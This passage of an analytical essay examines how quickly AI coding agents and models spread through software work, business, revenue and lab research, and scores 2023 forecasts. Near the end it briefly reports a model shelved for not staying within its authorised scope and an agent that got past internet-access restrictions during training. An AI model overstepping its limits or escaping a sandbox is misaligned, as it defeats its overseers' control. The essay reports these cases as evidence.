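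Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked developers who adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release. The gain in their output levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Practice alone should have produced a steadier rise.

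At the software company, too, the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Opus 4.5 was released, reaching about 90% by April 2026. So where developers already used AI tools regularly, a better model came into general use within about five months.

### From code to finished software

The company's reviewers couldn't keep up. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. As a result, the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Engineers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before. That is reassuring, but this measure misses code that works today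 and will be hard to maintain.

A doubling of pull requests therefore doesn't mean that customers got twice as much software. Demirer and colleagues measured later stages of development, using public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared their output about half a year after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

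| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents | Combined multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 |

The study found that AI without autonomous agents raised commits by about 145% and releases by 30%, so most of the gain in coding did not carry through to releases. The study is usually summarized as showing a 180% rise in coding activity, but that figure includes autonomous agents, so it isn't quite comparable with the 30%.

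The 20% figure for releases also combines tools with different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted the two other agents. This may simply be because Claude Code's early users were more skilled.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating each stage as a combination of what the previous stage supplies and the human work needed to turn it into something larger. Neither can easily replace the other. Their estimate of how easily, called the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, where zero would mean no replacement at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the output of a stage is

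output = (½ × supply^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

Each quantity is measured relative to its level before AI. Suppose that human work stays the same and AI increases the supply of code:

| Supply of code | Output after one human stage | Output after two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.09 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 1.10 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 1.10 times |

Increasing code output from double to unlimited adds almost nothing. Further gains have to come from the stages done by people, either because programmers move from writing code to reviewing it or because AI takes over some of the reviewing, as it did at the software company. Forecasters would expect far too much if they extrapolated from the first row of the GitHub results, and would miss the effect of AI reaching the later stages if they extrapolated from the last row.

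Some of the gap may also close with time. Quartz (2026) points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may have no formal release to count.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, which would be a failure to produce anything useful, or people may take time to find them, which would be a delay in diffusion. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

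### Adoption across the economy

Software companies are among the most eager users of AI. For American business as a whole, the best source is a Census Bureau survey, sent to 200,000 firms every two weeks, on whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The share that did rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept rising at that rate, about eight percentage points a year, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029.

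Comparisons over longer periods are misleading because the survey question changed. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey asked until November 2025 about AI used in "producing goods or services", and has since asked about AI used in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI was about 12% under the old wording in September 2025 and about 30% under the new wording by February 2026, so joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a surge in AI use.

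In October 2026, the bureau also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new term and 25.0% in the second, so the change has had no obvious effect.

A count of firms gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms had 32% of employees. By October, about 41% of the largest firms were using AI. Surveys of individuals also give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people were using generative AI for work in November 2025, presumably including some whose managers would have said their firm did not use AI.

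Measured AI adoption also depends heavily on what counts as use. In a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 86% said they used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). People who sign up for business training aren't typical owners, so neither figure applies to small firms in general. The gap between the figures is more informative, because a firm that asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement counts as a user even if it has none of the dependable systems that mark the end of the engineering lag.

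Firms used to be too optimistic about their own adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) also found that expectations from early 2025 were about right. Firms therefore no longer seem to show the planning fallacy when they predict whether they will use AI at all. The survey doesn't cover when a system will work well enough to rely on, which is harder to predict.

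Large firms are also moving faster than smaller ones with agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among those at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

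Thirty-seven percent of respondents credited AI with some effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. This fits the GitHub results, where large gains for individuals led to small gains in the final product.

The flat profit figure is weaker evidence of a delay than it looks. A company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count the same in both years. But the share of respondents reporting a large effect, defined as at least 5% of profit plus an impact they called significant, was also flat, at about 6%. All these answers are opinions, mostly from executives, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. About 20% of respondents said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of running costs, a delay that more engineering would only partly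 remove.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sales have grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. The revenue figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) comes from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025.

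A run rate converts recent sales into a yearly figure, so it isn't money the company has earned in a year. Anthropic's third-quarter sales multiplied by four come to $67 billion. None of these 2026 figures, including those in the filing, has had an annual audit.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain. PYMNTS gives a run rate near $50 billion, but in September the news site Axios reported nearly $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. The $20 billion difference roughly equals OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025. Even by the lower figure, sales have more than doubled in a year.

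This growth shows that models have practical uses, since customers have had several years to stop paying. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. At the company that doubled its pull requests, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on Claude Code per pull request therefore rose about 12-fold.

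The same example explains how revenue can grow quickly while the Census series rises slowly. A firm that moves from a few chatbot subscriptions to hundreds of coding agents pays many times more, but the Census had already counted it in the 25%.

The two companies' combined revenue run rate, about $131 billion on the lower figure for OpenAI, is also only around 0.1% of world output. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). If it does, the company will have financial trouble long before AI transforms the economy, because it has committed to spend $900.9 billion on buying or leasing computing capacity, about eleven years of revenue at October's rate.

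### Whether laboratories face the shortest delay

Kokotajlo and Cotra expected AI laboratories to use AI engineers well before other firms. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By contrast, three quarters of American firms don't use AI at all.

It is much less obvious that Anthropic is ahead of other software developers. The company in the study by He and colleagues reached about 90% in April, a month earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of lines of code and the other is a share of labelled pull requests, and Anthropic's staff can use new models before anyone else. But the comparison suggests that the main divide is between software and other work, and that being an AI laboratory adds only a small advantage in writing code.

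Anthropic isn't typical of AI developers either, at least judging by their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 AI organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. The true share must be higher, because AI often leaves no trace and laboratories keep their most important code private. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from the contributors who automated most. Those contributors had received less review than others even before agents existed, so automation explains only part of the gap.

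Writing code is one stage of research, and the laboratories' figures get smaller at later stages, much as GitHub's do. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. In November, METR estimated an acceleration of about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the two accounts may not differ by much. On either account, a company where AI writes most of the code is not yet progressing several times faster.

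OpenAI's agents still often need help with research tasks that would take a person several hours. In September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system able to do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI later estimated that agents complete 35% of tasks of that length. If that 35% includes tasks where people helped, and people still help with more than half of them, agents complete fewer than 18% alone.

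Evidence from the laboratories supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument more than the other. They began using agents widely within months of the agents becoming capable enough, without waiting for a polished product. But systems that work without human help have taken longer, even where the model's developers are close at hand. The short delay at laboratories therefore comes largely from their willingness to use unreliable tools, and it does not imply that they have already solved the reliability problem for everyone else.

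### From a trained model to a release

Laboratories also delay other people's use of a model by holding it after training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, after testing it for dangerous behaviour and training it further. For recent models, companies rarely announce when training ended, so counting from the first public sign of a model gives only a minimum for this delay.

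| Model | First known to exist | Release | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | March 2023 | Safety testing and further training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when METR tested an early version | April 2026, to selected organisations | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 at the latest | From 3 September 2026, in stages | Stronger controls on its hacking abilities |
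| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 at the latest | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

In two of these cases, the company deliberately withheld capabilities. Anthropic feared that Mythos Preview would be too useful to attackers, so it first gave access only to organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities after judging that they had reached "Critical", the highest level in its own risk framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group can use the full abilities. Nearly all of Astra's other capabilities reached customers on schedule or close to it.

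GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a safety decision, but the fault behind it is also a failure of reliability. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a danger to the public if it is good at hacking, and it is useless to an insurer regardless of its hacking ability. Until somebody corrects the fault, the delay counts as engineering lag, whatever reason the company gives for it.

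Deliberate pauses can also slow training. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. In late September, after one of its agents got past restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

So far, the known holds have mostly lasted weeks or months, which is short compared with the years that Cotra or Erdil allowed for engineering and adoption. But these holds don't establish a trend towards faster releases. One lasted seven months in 2022 and another lasted at least four weeks in 2026, and the later figure excludes any time before OpenAI mentioned the model. How long the next hold lasts will depend on what the company finds, and perhaps on what governments allow. The AI Futures Project assumes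 that nobody holds AI back, so its dates are too early for anyone who expects more cases like GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How the 2023 predictions have fared

In Erdil's scenario, each leading laboratory would earn $30 billion a year after ten years, in about 2033. If Anthropic's sales stay at October's level, it will earn about $37 billion in the second half of 2026 alone. OpenAI's run rate is also well above $30 billion on either estimate. Erdil, who expected less from the next few years than any other participant, chose this measure himself, and his date was about seven years too late.

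This counts against his view of how quickly AI would become worth paying for, but less against his view that people would be slow to use it widely. He expected a delay of years even with perfect digital workers, and three quarters of American firms still report that they don't use today's much less capable AI.

Cotra made the opposite mistake about one product, expecting it too early. She thought that by about the time AI could do half-hour programming tasks, she would be using an assistant that could book flights, reserve tables and shop for simple goods. When she looked back at the debate, AI could already do programming tasks of an hour or more, but she still had no assistant that she wanted to use. Meanwhile, performance on tasks that take people a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected.

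The forecast's error about the order is more revealing than its error about the dates. Coding agents became useful at laboratories before the assistants arrived, although booking a flight takes less skill than fixing a program. That fits Narayanan's point that AI tools are less useful where their mistakes have serious consequences. Cotra said her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's if the assistants had also arrived on time. Kokotajlo didn't think rapid AI research required the assistants, and the order in which the tools arrived supports him so far.

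Kokotajlo predicted the direction of events better than their timing. During the debate, he sketched a scenario in which a model larger than GPT-4 appeared in early 2024 and became a popular general-purpose agent by that autumn. He later said that several stages had happened a few months late. He also said that the scenario had been a thought experiment, slightly faster than he expected, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. It is too early to score his median for AGI, which was 2027.

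After the debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil looked for an event that one of them expected soon and the other didn't. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments. He thought that within four years, by late 2027, he could probably use AI instead of engineers to carry out most of them, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen years. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents have already done all the engineering for two research projects without help, but they failed at designing the experiments and interpreting the results, which Kokotajlo had planned to do himself.
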